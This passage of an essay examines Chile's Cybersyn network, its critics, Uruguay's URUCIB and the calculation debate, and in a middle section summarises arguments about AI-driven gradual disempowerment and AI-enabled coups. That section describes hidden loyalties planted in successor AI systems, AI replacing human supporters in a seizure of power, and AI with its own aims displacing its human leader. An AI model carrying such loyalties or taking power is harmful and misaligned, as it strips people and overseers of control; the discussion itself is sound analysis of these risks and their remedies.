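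Gustavo Silva, who was in charge of energy at CORFO, told Medina in 2003 that the network had coordinated 200 trucks loyal to the government against 40,000 striking drivers. The figure comes from his memory alone, and even if it is right, those trucks can't have replaced the strikers. Suppose an ordinary truck makes one delivery a day and comes back empty. A truck with two drivers working shifts, and a load arranged by telex for every return journey, might do four times as much. The 200 trucks would then have done the work of 800, which is 2 per cent of the striking fleet. If food, fuel and medicine made up a tenth of normal freight, moving them would have required the work of 4,000 ordinary trucks. On these invented but fairly generous assumptions, the loyal trucks carried a fifth of the essentials.

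The rest must have come some other way, or people went without. Trains could carry some of it, and towns presumably lived off their stocks. Workers who kept factories open mattered at least as much as the telexes, because directing trucks well was useless if they had nothing to collect.

The strike also ended in a political settlement that brought three senior military officers into Allende's cabinet. If their presence helped get the strikers back to work, the network gave the government time to reach a settlement but did not defeat the strike. Most of the testimony in the network's favour comes from people who built it, used it or gained from it. Flores, for example, believed that his handling of the strike was why Allende made him minister of the economy.

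The government's later actions are the best evidence that the network helped. CORFO created a Directorate of Informatics to connect more industries, and officials used the telexes again in the next transport strike. People in a crisis don't usually return to a tool that failed them in the last one. Medina seems about right in concluding that the network helped the government survive, while granting elsewhere that the size of its contribution is open to question.

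### What the government paid, and the coup

The civilian government had needed the armed forces to get through the strike, and it gave them a place in government by bringing officers into the cabinet. General Carlos Prats, the head of the armed forces and later interior minister, had already taken an interest in the possible military uses of Cybersyn's operations room.

The engineers also gained influence. On 6 November Herman Schwember wrote to Beer: "The growth of our actual influence and power has exceeded our best imagination." Flores was a new minister whom the opposition hardly knew, and he thought he could win support by cultivating "a certain myth" about his scientific qualifications. Nobody had voted to give the engineers this influence, and the workers whom Beer wanted to put in charge of the system gained nothing comparable. Flores later told Medina that his room had won the government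 a lot during the strike, but that it was not going to stop tanks, planes and bigger strikes.

Popular Unity increased its representation from a third to almost 45 per cent in the congressional elections of March 1973. The government took this as a sign that it could survive, and the opposition panicked. Prices had risen by 183 per cent in a year. In August the truckers struck again, and officials again used the telexes to find out which trucks were available and which roads were open. This time the opposition attacked the trucks, buses and trains that were still running, which the network could report but not prevent, and by the middle of the month twenty people were dead.

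On 11 September the armed forces rebelled, first in Valparaíso and then in Santiago. Allende made his last radio broadcast shortly after nine in the morning. By noon, jets were firing rockets at the presidential palace, and by two o'clock Allende was dead. Members of the Cybersyn team left CORFO's headquarters carrying project documents. The new regime imprisoned Vicente Poblete, the former general manager of the Yarur mill, for 744 days and tortured him. Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship lasted until 1990.

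### Refusing to work as a check on power

A strike works when the strikers are hard to do without. Better coordination makes them easier to do without, because the people still working can achieve more.

The invented figures for the trucks show by how much. If essentials are a tenth of freight and trucks run as usual, the government needs a tenth of the drivers, and the strikers have to keep more than 90 per cent of them at home to cut off supplies. If coordination makes each truck four times as productive, the government needs only 2.5 per cent, and the strikers have to hold more than 97.5 per cent. In general, with e for the essential share of the work and m for the multiplier, a strike succeeds only if the share of people who join it exceeds:

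1 − e/m

As m grows, this fraction approaches 1, meaning that everybody must strike. A unanimous strike can still succeed while trucks need drivers, but not once trucks can drive, load and repair themselves.

Whether that is a loss depends on who is striking and against whom. The truckers of 1972 were using their leverage against an elected government, some of them in the hope of a coup, and many people would be glad that the network weakened their strike. But a similar network would help a dictator facing a general strike in the same way. In 1973 the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited Beer to build them something similar, and he complained of the false position this put him in.

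Two works published in 2025 extend this reasoning to AI. One describes how humans could gradually lose influence without anyone intending it, and the other describes a deliberate seizure of power.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why governments, markets and cultures serve people reasonably well in many countries. One is deliberate control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The other is that these institutions can't function without human work and thought, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse, so it has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content, even if its rulers care nothing for them. An employer has a similar reason to listen to a union.

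The next premise is that AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in most of this work. Employers and ministries adopt it because their competitors do. Strikes lose their force, and a state that no longer relies on taxes from wages has less reason to look after former workers. Deliberate control also weakens. Consumers without wages have little to spend, so their choices count for less, and voters find it harder to direct a government that they barely understand and that doesn't depend on them.

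Some institutions already reward things that are bad for people, such as products that hold their attention when they should be asleep. AI systems could pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff, who sometimes object or get tired. When people lose influence in one area, they become more likely to lose it elsewhere, since firms with few human employees can spend their profits on lobbying for rules that suit them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this process would leave people permanently unable to influence the institutions they need to survive, even though no AI system had rebelled and no one had planned it.

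One institution might correct another. If the economy stops needing workers, an elected government could tax the firms that own the AI and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same pressures act on the state, the economy and culture together, so the state may be losing its dependence on citizens just when they most need its help. This argument is serious but not conclusive. Pensioners do little paid work, yet in many democracies they do well out of the state because they vote. They may, however, rely on the goodwill of a working majority who expect to grow old themselves. There has been no known country where almost everyone was in the pensioners' position, so their success is only moderately reassuring.

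The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, and that people appear in them as onlookers. History suggests that people would organise, as English textile workers did when they broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and as farm labourers did when they attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Resistance to AI has already ranged from hunger strikes to the 2023 Hollywood strike, in which writers demanded rules on its use. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. A country with strong labour law and social security might also absorb a shock that another could not.

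Jedlička is right that the outcome isn't automatic and that a forecast without politics leaves out something large. But most of the examples come from periods when employers still needed workers. The writers could bargain because only they could supply the scripts studios wanted, or at least supply them well enough. The machine-breakers had less to bargain with, and Jedlička acknowledges that their direct impact was often short-lived. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, while it can still cause disruption. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a government with AI-assisted security forces could contain a later revolt. If so, Jedlička's objection mainly affects how likely people are to act in time, and doesn't show that they would keep their leverage if they waited.

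Kulveit and colleagues discuss remedies that include measuring how much influence people still have, limiting what AI may decide, and taxing the revenue it generates. Each remedy puts whoever adopts it first at a disadvantage, because a firm or country that keeps people in their jobs to preserve their bargaining power will be competing with others that don't.

### The argument about AI-enabled coups

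Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the same dependence but describes how someone could seize power once it disappears. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out orders and a workforce to keep the economy going. This spreads power, because any of these people can hesitate, leak information or refuse. The report considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, far beyond what was available when it was published in April 2025. With robots to do the physical work, such systems could replace all these people, and their owner could make them loyal to one person. A coup would then need no human supporters. Strikes and civil disobedience against the new ruler might achieve nothing, and the ruler could eventually discard any allies who had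 helped.

Military AI could acquire this loyalty in several ways. A head of state who is also commander-in-chief has a legitimate reason to insist that it obey presidential orders, and in a crisis the armed forces might deploy it before anyone had decided what should happen when those orders are illegal. The head of an AI company could have its systems build a hidden loyalty into their successors, which would pass it on to later systems, including some that control an army's drones. A small group might also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to hack other people's weapons or build its own. None of these routes requires replacing the whole army. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and some took only a few battalions because the plotters could prevent other troops from intervening.

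Armies would surely test their equipment for this. Forethought expects them to, but doubts that testing would be enough if the company under inspection had much better AI than the inspectors or gave them too little access to its training data. That doubt is plausible when one company is far ahead, but less convincing when several are close together, since each has the skill and motive to expose a rival. Forethought agrees that a single dominant project would be much more dangerous, but still sees a serious risk with several.

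A plotter would also have to trust the AI. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* points out that replacing human supporters with AI leaves few humans to keep the AI in check, which makes it very easy for systems with their own aims to take power. This risk might deter a cautious general, but not one who mistakenly believed the systems were loyal, and everyone else would be worse off for that mistake. Forethought accepts that such a coup might succeed, only for the AI to displace its leader later.

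The report's remedies are meant to restore, in machines, something like the soldier's power to refuse orders. Developers would train AI to obey the law and reject orders that break it. No single officer could command enough autonomous weapons for a coup, several independent companies would supply them, and each weapon would have a simple off-switch under human control. More tentatively, the report suggests that such weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens.

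These rules are hard to write. In a constitutional crisis, officials disagree about what the law is, and generals may not want weapons that decide this for themselves. Forethought notes that letting a committee decide would give the committee the power to stage a coup. A leader bent on seizing power could also try to remove the safeguards first. The report answers that a president can't rewrite a supplier's contract alone, and that many people who would take power if it were easy won't try if it is difficult. That is a reason to expect fewer coups, though the safeguards would be least likely to stop the most determined plotters.

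Forethought expects AI to weaken citizens' hold on governments even without a coup. It compares the effect to the "resource curse", in which governments that live on oil or mineral income often become less accountable because they don't depend on taxing their people. The resource curse is also useful evidence for the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, since it concerns real states, but it is limited because the pattern doesn't always hold and oil states still need human soldiers and officials.

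### Drivers, telex operators and soldiers

The Chilean strike supports only the first part of this reasoning. It is plausible that better information let the government hold out with less cooperation than it would otherwise have needed. But the government still needed people to drive the 200 trucks past the strikers and type the 2,000 daily messages. If the telex operators had joined the strike, the emergency centre's messages would have stopped. Allende also depended on supporters who were free to desert him and on an electorate that voted five months later. In terms of the formula, the network raised m somewhat, whereas both arguments about AI concern what happens when m has no practical limit. The Chilean case can't show whether m will reach that point.

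The coup is a reason not to rely too heavily on human soldiers to protect a democracy. Forethought observes that mature democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. In 1973 Chile had the longest record of uninterrupted democratic rule in Latin America, going back to 1932, yet enough of its soldiers followed orders for the coup to succeed. Cybersyn made no difference to this because it dealt with yarn, fuel and trucks, and even a better economic network would have had no more authority over the air force. The danger in Forethought's scenarios is greatest where the same kind of system runs both the offices and the weapons.

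Human refusal may have had one small effect after the coup. The military tried several times to understand Cybersyn, and when it could not, it dismantled the operations room. It had captured the screens and chairs, but the engineers who could have explained the system had left with some of the documents. The officers may simply have lost interest in a half-finished room. But if they had wanted to use it, they would have needed the team's help, which they would not have needed with an AI system that could run and explain itself.

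## Critics of the viable system model, and what happened in Uruguay

Cybersyn had political critics before the coup. British newspapers and magazines began reporting on it in January 1973, and on 15 February Joseph Hanlon wrote in *New Scientist* that it "vastly increases the power at the top". Beer had argued the opposite the day before, in a lecture at Brighton called "Fanfare for Effective Freedom". Pickering recounts in *The Cybernetic Brain* that H. R. J. Grosch, of the US National Bureau of Standards, then called Beer a liar in the same magazine. Grosch wrote that Chile could not possibly have built such a system, and that humanity was lucky it hadn't. Beer replied that he would rather use computers for the people than to spy on a citizen's credit.

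Academics made more careful objections over the next eight years. The business scholar Rod Thomas collected and tried to answer them in *Is the Viable System Model of organization inimical to the concept of human freedom?* (2006). Most of the objections concern who sets the goals and who can correct the people at the top, which Beer's five functions leave open.

### Freedom as something to calculate

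John Adams reviewed the Brighton lecture in 1973 and called Beer's model a "computerized model of a tyranny". He wrote that it worked for the worker and the minister just as it did for a dog and his trainer or a slave and his master. He particularly disliked Beer's claim that freedom is computable, meaning that anyone who knew an organisation's purpose could in principle calculate how much freedom its parts could have. Beer admitted that this sounded heartless, but he thought that if people treated freedom and oppression only as rival values, each side would follow its own interest and they would fight to the death. Adams replied that the doctrine amounted to the slogan "Liberty is Control", which workers could chant along with "War is Peace".

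Such a calculation is possible, but it depends on a value judgement. Cybersyn's design gave each factory a recovery time to fix a problem before headquarters heard of it. Suppose a mill has 100 faults a year and loses a tonne of yarn for each day a fault lasts. Left alone, the workers would fix 60 of the faults after one day, 20 after three days and 10 after ten days, but could not fix the last 10. Headquarters can fix any fault as soon as it hears of it. A longer recovery time therefore loses more yarn but leads to fewer interventions. To choose the best recovery time, somebody has to decide how many tonnes of yarn it is worth losing to avoid an intervention.

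| Recovery time | Yarn lost (tonnes) | Interventions | Total cost if an intervention counts as 2 tonnes | Total cost if it counts as 20 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100 | 40 | 180 | 900 |
| 3 days | 180 | 20 | 220 | 580 |
| 10 days | 320 | 10 | 340 | 520 |

A planner who counts only the engineers' travel expenses might choose 2 tonnes, which gives the mill one day, while one who thinks workers should run their own factory might choose 20 tonnes, which gives it ten. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, but they disagree about the value of leaving the mill alone, which the model can't determine.

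Adams wrote that giving one side a stronger means of control was a problem only if people disputed the objectives, and that Beer and Allende seemed to consider such a dispute a remote possibility. But the objectives were the main thing people disputed in Chile in 1973.

Thomas defends the idea that liberty can be a kind of control. He imagines a conference delegate who wants tea in the morning and coffee at lunch. She will get them only if the caterers have both drinks and she has a way to tell them what she wants. Ashby's law, that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the situations it faces, describes what she needs to be free. The example works because the delegate is the one in control, but the law also describes what a trainer needs to control a dog. Adams therefore went too far in calling the model a tyranny, since free people can use it too, but he was right that it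 would serve a master equally well.

### Who controls the controller

In 1977, Patrick Rivett objected by asking, "Who controls the controller?" Beer's diagram does not show who controls a national government. Peter Checkland, a systems theorist at Lancaster University, was more concerned about the people lower down. Reviewing one of Beer's books in 1980, he wrote that Beer would dearly like to call the operating units autonomous, but that they had only the freedom "compatible with systemic cohesion". Checkland thought this limit ought to scare people, because a single definition of the system applied to everyone in it.

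Beer's rule was that the higher levels should intervene only as much as cohesion requires. This is a real limit, and many head offices observe no such limit. Every organisation restricts its parts somehow, so it is no great objection that Beer's units are not completely free. Checkland's point matters more when people disagree about what cohesion requires. Suppose a health service wants to close a hospital's maternity unit because it believes the hospital's finances will otherwise collapse, while the midwives think the hospital could reduce its car park instead. Beer's rule doesn't settle the disagreement, because the health service decides how much intervention cohesion requires.

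Pickering argues that the critics misread the diagram. They imagined orders flowing down from the top, whereas Beer meant neighbouring levels to bargain by mutual veto, as Systems 3 and 4 do. The hospital could veto the closure, and the health service would have to return with another plan. As far as Pickering can tell, the critics never discussed this feature, although it was the model's most distinctive. He is right that it makes the model much less authoritarian on paper, but he concedes that the people at the top can easily switch it off. During the strike of October 1972, the government used the telex network for surveillance and command, without any such bargaining. A veto protects a hospital only if the health service cannot cancel it, and nothing in Beer's five functions prevents the health service from doing so.

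The critics had a similar worry about the alarms. Beer assumed that managers who received an alarm would send help, but managers mainly interested in profit might use a list of alarms to decide which plant to close. Pickering suggests Beer could have replied that a brain doesn't discard an arm because it has pins and needles, but admits that this reply mostly casts doubt on comparing firms with bodies.

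Werner Ulrich, who wrote the longest critique, objected that the alarms were automatic. Experienced managers learn which bad figures to pass on and which to withhold, so they can shield a workshop from a vindictive boss, but they can also hide a report about a dangerous boiler. Whether it is better to let them decide depends on how the people above them are likely to behave, and Rivett had asked who would control those people.

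### Ulrich on where the purpose comes from

Ulrich's critique, published in 1981, relies on Immanuel Kant's distinction between theoretical reason, which explains what is the case, and practical reason, which helps people decide what they ought to do. For example, a doctor uses theoretical reason to work out that a drug will probably give a patient three more months of life, but the patient needs practical reason to decide whether three months of nausea are worth having.

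Ulrich argued that the viable system model offers only theoretical reason. It shows how an organisation can keep itself stable without an outside controller, which he called intrinsic control. But the organisation's purpose has to come from somewhere else, and the model doesn't help the people inside it choose one. Ulrich concluded that Cybersyn's built-in purpose was efficient production and that it "helped" workers only to become better tools. The project's political aim was democratic socialism, but he thought the system itself was closer to "managerial fascism".

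Thomas replies, first, that production mattered a great deal in Chile. Allende's coalition estimated that half a million families were homeless, that another half million lacked adequate drainage, drinking water or light, and that half of all children under fifteen were malnourished. People in that position have few choices, and more productive factories could have given them more choices. Thomas's second reply is that the model is value-free because it describes how viable systems work, much as a law of nature would, and so is not to blame for what a government does with it.

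The first reply shows that "fascism" was a silly word for an elected government's attempt to produce more food and cloth, but it does not explain why the workers who made the cloth should have had so little say. In the second reply, Thomas more or less grants Ulrich's main point, because a value-free model provides no basis for choosing aims. This would not be a fault in a calculating tool, but Beer had presented his work as a way of designing freedom. In *No hay gato*, the Uruguayan engineer Ganón (2021) quotes Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. By this standard, Cybersyn's purpose at the Yarur mill was to send production figures to Santiago, whatever Beer and Allende had hoped.

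Pickering thinks Ulrich was wrong, at least in principle, because Beer did consider how an organisation might discover new goals. Pollsters can ask only about things they have thought of. With the household meters of Project Cyberfolk, a politician could have proposed a wild idea on television and seen at once that people loved it. Beer's son Simon built ten of these meters, wired them to one large dial and took them to Chile, where a group of fifteen friends tried them out. The friends soon learned to rig the result, and they unsettled one lecturer by switching back and forth between approval and disapproval.

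A test on fifteen friends who were enjoying themselves is weak evidence, and a later version of the meters might have worked. But the meters were an addition to the model. Chile never introduced them, and its planners could use the five functions without them, so Ulrich's central objection still applies.

### Two philosophical tests

Thomas argues more broadly that the critics' idea of freedom was too simple. He borrows from the philosopher A. J. Ayer the image of a playing-space, which contains all the options open to a person. One can ask how many obstacles are in the space, how large it is, and who set its edges. A person may be free in one of these respects but not in another. The residents of a company town might have good houses, a wide choice of jobs and clubs, and nobody stopping them from using any of it, even though the company planned it all without asking them. Ayer thought nearly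 everyone would call the members of a scientifically planned society unfree, simply because other people had settled the pattern of their lives in advance.

Thomas says that Beer's writings deal with all three considerations and that Beer's critics ignored them. This is too kind to Beer and unfair to the critics. Ashby's law does deal with obstacles, and a plan to raise production deals with the size of the space. But on who sets the edges of the space, Thomas can offer only Beer's discussion of how managers come to hold their beliefs, whether by conditioning, authority, prior assumptions or science. That discussion does not address who has the right to decide, which, as Thomas himself observes, is what Adams, Rivett and Ulrich were all asking about.

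Allende does better by Karl Popper's standard. Popper thought "Who should rule?" was the wrong question, because even the answer "the people" fails if the people choose a tyrant. He asked instead how to organise institutions so that bad rulers cannot do too much damage. By his test, a state is free if its citizens can in practice change the government without bloodshed when a majority wants to. Allende passes this test easily. He sat in the Senate for twenty-five years and lost three presidential elections before winning one.

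Allende therefore passes Popper's test, but for reasons unrelated to Beer's model. Rivett can be answered the same way, since Chilean voters could control the controller until elections ended in September 1973. Cybersyn does worse if one applies the test below the presidency, since mill workers could not vote out CORFO's textile committee.

### Tests of the model in practice

Some of the critics' objections would matter less if the model clearly made organisations work better. In *Governance for intelligent organizations*, Schwaninger (2018) combines case studies with a large-sample study and concludes that managers can have high confidence in the model. A large sample is better evidence than Beer's list of his own consultancies, especially if researchers measure the five functions separately from success. If managers rated their own firms, for example, those at thriving firms might praise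 their planning departments just because the firms were thriving.

Schwaninger's conclusion concerns performance. He recommends the model to leaders as a superior way to diagnose and design their organisations, especially in turbulent times. Even if every organisation with the five functions outlived every organisation without them, Rivett's question would remain open, because survival does not show that an organisation's members accepted its purpose or could remove its leaders.

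Evidence about legitimacy has to come from people inside the organisation. Fox (2023), in *Dis/agreement in participatory organisations*, draws on five case studies of groups that already wanted to run themselves democratically, including the Suma cooperative and an ecovillage at Cloughjordan. The model's difficulty was a major obstacle for these groups. Fox writes of "VSM fatigue" and "priesthoods", and warns that the technical language can create inequalities of power. Some people responded by translating the model into something friendlier, such as Suma's doughnut version. Fox also proposes "spaces of dissent", where members can disagree openly.

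Hanlon had predicted that many people would see Beer as "the supertechnocrat of them all". Fox's cases support a milder version of this complaint. A model that takes months to learn gives some power to whoever has learned it, even in a cooperative where nobody is trying to take over.

### A president's information system in Uruguay

Beer had another chance to try his ideas in 1985, when Uruguay returned to democracy after twelve years of military rule. The new president, Julio María Sanguinetti, took over an office that had no computers. He asked Víctor Ganón, an engineer, to suggest a solution. In 1975, as a student in London, Ganón had read Beer's Brighton lecture and told his wife that somebody should do the same in Uruguay. In *Stafford Beer y URUCIB*, Ganón recalls writing to offer Beer "a second chance in Latin America". Beer replied that he had been waiting twelve years for such a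 letter.

They called the project URUCIB, from the Spanish for "cybernetic Uruguay". Three of its four parts closely resembled parts of Cybersyn: a data network that ran over telex lines, a Management Centre like the operations room in Santiago, and a statistical filter called Ciberfiltro, which used the same forecasting method as the Chilean one. Ganón lists the fourth part as an application of the viable system model, in place of Cybersyn's economic simulator. The technology was much better than Chile's. Computers collected the figures and passed them to a PC in the presidency, which ran the filter and automatically sent any alerts to the Management Centre. Ganón says the same cycle could take more than two weeks in Chile, whereas Sanguinetti could learn what had happened the day before.

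Beer met President Sanguinetti on 3 July 1986. Sanguinetti sent for a folder that the central bank gave him every month and leafed past the monetary statistics to a page near the end. It listed his favourite indicators, including the milk delivered to the national dairy cooperative, bus tickets sold in Montevideo, and cement consumption. He explained that he was a politician and wanted to know how people were feeling, and that he had advisers to study the rest. Beer had feared that economists would take over the project, and he was delighted.

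Beer wanted all the indicators to come from models and flow charts of the organisations concerned, as in Chile, because he thought these would give the earliest warning of trouble. Ganón's team also wanted to include Sanguinetti's favourite indicators and data from the economy ministry and the central bank. They thought Beer's method ignored markets and customers, and the two sides never agreed. After his fourth visit, in 1987, Beer asked them to describe him as a consultant instead of a co-director, and predicted that the project would take many years to complete. It was ready ten months later, and Sanguinetti used it from October 1988 until the end of his term.

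URUCIB was in one respect more accountable than Cybersyn, because an elected president, Sanguinetti, chose some of the indicators himself, whereas in Chile engineers chose them. Sanguinetti also had the team brief committees of both houses of the legislature, so elected politicians outside the government knew that the system existed.

### What Uruguay left out

Espejo, who had directed Cybersyn in Chile, read Ganón's book and wrote to him in December 2019. The filter and the Management Centre impressed him, but he found no results from the viable system model. In his view, Uruguay had built an executive information system, a set of screens that keeps senior people informed. He wrote that such a system might make a society more efficient, but not necessarily more effective. He also wrote that Beer lost interest as the project moved in this direction.

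Espejo thought that URUCIB lacked "variety engineering", which means deliberately arranging what people at each level can see and do. He argued that balancing variety also balances power. Among people who share a purpose, those who can distinguish more situations and respond in more ways have more influence over what happens. Suppose a state electricity company has to send its daily figures to the president. If its staff also receive good information and have the authority to act on it, they can solve most problems themselves and argue with the president about the others. If they can only send the figures, the president gains power over them. Espejo says that the Soviet system used the coercive alternative, in which managers reduce what everyone else can do, and that many capitalist firms use it today.

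In comments on an earlier article by Espejo, Ganón had objected that stressing the balance of varieties could have turned the model into an ideology. In his own account, he maintains that URUCIB's basic scheme was practically identical to Cybersyn's. One of URUCIB's four teams worked on viable system models and flow charts of Uruguay's industries. The English edition of his book, Metaphorum's *URUguay CIBernético*, is subtitled "Successfully implementing Stafford Beer's ideas".

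Espejo seems right about the result. Ganón describes models that the team drew, but no ministry or state company that gave its staff more authority because of them. Ganón's objection is still reasonable, because how much power the employees of a state company should have is a political question, and a technical group in the president's office had no mandate to settle it. Espejo denies that his approach is ideological, yet he also says that choosing between strategies reveals one's ideology. His claim about power also assumes that people already agree on the purpose, and Adams's complaint was that they often don't. A president who gives a company's staff more authority can also usually take it back.

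The software spread more easily than the organisational ideas. Uruguay transferred URUCIB to the province of Buenos Aires in 1990 and to the presidencies of Nicaragua and Argentina in 1991. Espejo's consultancy sold a version of the filter to private companies such as Hoechst and 3M, but found that they were more interested in help with their structure. This may be because many of these companies already had their own computer departments, while a president without a computer would want the screens first.

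### Beer's warning about the tools

Before the coup, Beer grew so frustrated with the bureaucracy around Cybersyn that he considered resigning, according to a *New Yorker* article quoted in *cybernetics and planned economies* (2018). He warned that if people took his invention apart and kept only the tools, those tools could become instruments of oppression.

He soon had reason to think so. At the end of July 1973, Allende's political opponents sent him messages. They considered Cybersyn the best project of Allende's government, and the man who expected to succeed Allende intended to continue it without any "nonsense" about worker participation. Beer found these approaches obnoxious. The military dismantled the operations room, so it is not known what such a successor would have done with Cybersyn.

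Uruguay did keep the tools but little of the rest. Because the team worked for the presidency, it could request data from any public body, including agencies and local governments that had a good deal of independence by law. Alerts went straight to the Management Centre, and Ganón mentions no recovery time in which an agency could fix a problem first. Beer himself urged that warnings reach the Centre without delay or censorship. He also recommended democratic and social indicators, so that nobody would see the project as technocratic. The president would have learned more about the public from these indicators, but they would not have increased public control over the presidency.

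None of the accounts of URUCIB reports that anyone used it to oppress people. Most of the detail comes from the man who ran it, which weakens the evidence, but there are two good reasons to believe that nobody did. Many of the figures were national totals, so Sanguinetti could see from a fall in milk deliveries that dairy farming was in trouble, but not which farmer to punish. He also had to deal with a legislature and an election. The opposition candidate, Luis Alberto Lacalle, won that election in November 1989 and inherited the system. Ganón says that Lacalle used it throughout his term, while José-Carlos Mariátegui writes in Umbau's *Hidden Histories of Technology and Cybernetics in Latin America* that it was gradually dismantled after the change of government.

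Beer was therefore right that taking the tools out of the model could lead to oppression, but Uruguay shows that it does not do so by itself. His warning also suggests, less plausibly, that the complete model would have been safe. In the early 1970s, a Peruvian research centre called CENTRO drew on Beer's ideas to draft a real-time control system for state enterprises, meant to protect autonomy at every level of industry. But CENTRO was working for a military government, and no design for a control system could have given Peruvians a way to vote that government out.

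URUCIB resembles AI-run administration only in that software collected the figures and selected which ones to bring to the president's attention. Officials still had to carry out any decision, and they could argue, delay or refuse.

### Mexico and Colombia

Beer had worked in Mexico in 1983, two years before Ganón's letter reached him. Mariátegui's *Beyond Project Cybersyn* (2025) describes how Beer spent more than a year trying to improve food distribution, while the money went to "aviators", a Mexican term for officials who draw a salary without turning up. He set out the problem in a memo to President Miguel de la Madrid. Beer later told Ganón that he had become a great expert on corruption, and Ganón's *URUCIB* (2022) adds that he had to flee the country to avoid prison. Better information was of little use in Mexico, because some of the people who could have acted on it were profiting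 from the problem. Beer's client there had been the planning ministry, which is partly why he insisted on working directly for the president in Uruguay.

Colombia used the organisational model that Uruguay had largely left out. Angela Espinosa, a Colombian cybernetician, initiated a project in which Espejo worked with the National Audit Office from 1995 to 1998 on what he called second-order auditing. He used "second-order" to mean studying how the people in an organisation observe and respond to one another, as well as its inputs and outputs. *Beyond Project Cybersyn* cites Colombia and Uruguay as evidence that the model can foster real organisational democracy. On Espejo's account, Uruguay is a poor example because it hardly used the model.

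Colombia is a more promising case, because an audit office exists to check the rest of the government. If the model helped the auditors do their job, it strengthened a check that Beer's five functions do not provide. Espejo calls the project a significant application, but he proposed it, and accounts from officials whom the auditors caught would be more convincing.

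## Can computation replace the market? A simulation from 2026

Most of Cybersyn's critics asked who would control the planners. Since 1920, economists had raised a different objection, that even trusted planners could not plan an economy well without market prices. The dispute over this claim is called the socialist calculation debate. If the objection is right, better computers would not have rescued Allende's economy, and AI will not make planning work now.

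### Prices and scattered knowledge

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the debate. Suppose a planner can build a bridge from 1,000 tonnes of steel, or from 600 tonnes of steel and 3,000 tonnes of concrete. The better choice depends on what else people could do with the steel and concrete. In a market, prices reflect those other uses, so an engineer can compare the cost of the two designs. Mises argued that if the state owned every steelworks and cement works, nobody would really be buying or selling steel, no genuine price would form, and the planner could not tell which bridge was more wasteful.

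Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, replied in 1936 that planners do need prices but can find them by trial and error. A planning board would announce a price for steel, and the managers of state firms would treat it as given. The board would lower the price if steel piled up and raise it if steel ran short. The Streetwise Professor blog post *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem* points out that something similar now happens in electricity. American grid operators collect offers from power stations and bids from buyers, sometimes for periods as short as five minutes, and an algorithm works out which stations should run. So Lange's idea can work for a single product that is easy to measure. But the companies making these offers lose their own money if they misjudge their costs, while Lange's managers would not have risked theirs.

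Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian, thought Lange had missed the main difficulty. The knowledge a board would need is scattered among millions of people. A haulier knows that a lorry is coming back half empty, and a foreman knows how to coax a worn machine through a shift. Some of this knowledge is out of date by the evening, and some is skill that people cannot put into words. Hayek argued in 1945 that prices let people act on such knowledge without anyone collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers everywhere use less of it, though few of them know about the mine.

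In *Towards a New Socialism* (1993), Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell returned to the question with modern computers in mind. They proposed planning in physical units and hours of labour, with a computer working out how much of each product is needed to make the others and adjusting the plan until it balances. This is a good answer to the objection that the arithmetic would take too long, but a weaker one to Hayek, because somebody still has to enter local facts, such as the half-empty lorry, into even the fastest computer.

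### Beer, Hayek and Chile's two experiments

Beer and Hayek met once, in 1960, at a symposium on self-organisation at the University of Illinois. *Spontaneity and Control* (Hancock, 2024) describes how Beer presented a design for an automatic factory with a "brain" that might be made of living creatures. He later tried water fleas that had eaten iron filings, but they excreted the filings and spoiled the experiment. Beer wrote in his diary that Hayek had found his approach a revelation.

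Both men believed nobody could know an economy completely. Hayek concluded that governments should set general rules and let order form by itself. Beer thought a regulator could steer a system without understanding its inner workings, provided the regulator could adapt and reorganise itself. His design for Chile therefore collected only a few figures from each factory and left the rest to the people who worked there.

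Hayek thought prices should guide the system, while Beer thought human flourishing, which he called "eudemony", should guide it. In a passage that Red Wedge quotes, Beer described money as "a constraint" on systems that pursue eudemony. On this view, a hospital has to stay within its budget, but a surplus does not show that it is helping its patients.

Beer and Hayek differed even more in their politics. Beer thought that making politics serve the market endangered freedom, while Hayek thought that the market protected it. Hancock writes that Beer favoured economic centralisation and Hayek political centralisation. The description of Beer fits Cybersyn as it ran better than it fits his intentions. P2P Foundation's *Stafford Beer’s Organizational Cybernetics* quotes his 1973 lectures, in which he called for "a major devolution of power". The description of Hayek is fair. He visited Pinochet's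 Chile in 1977 and later told the newspaper *El Mercurio*: "I prefer a liberal dictator to democratic government lacking liberalism." Beer never said anything like this, though critics had called his model authoritarian.

*Designing freedom* (Lehto and Paniagua, 2025) calls the policies of Allende and Pinochet "twin experiments in cyber-socialism and neoliberalism". Pinochet's junta lifted price controls, returned nationalised firms to selected private owners, cut public spending and dismissed about 200,000 public employees, according to The Brooklyn Rail (2026). A magazine article excerpted in Syscoi's *Cybersyn in The Economist* (2021) also presents Allende's computers and Pinochet's economists as the two sides of the calculation debate.

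Chile is a poor test of that debate. Cybersyn monitored factories for trouble but never calculated what the whole economy should produce. Nobody was eager to rely on CHECO, the simulator that came closest to doing so. The market experiment began under a military dictatorship, so opponents could not vote against it. Comparing the results would mostly mean comparing an elected government under siege with a regime that had silenced its opposition.

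### Sandbu's argument about AI

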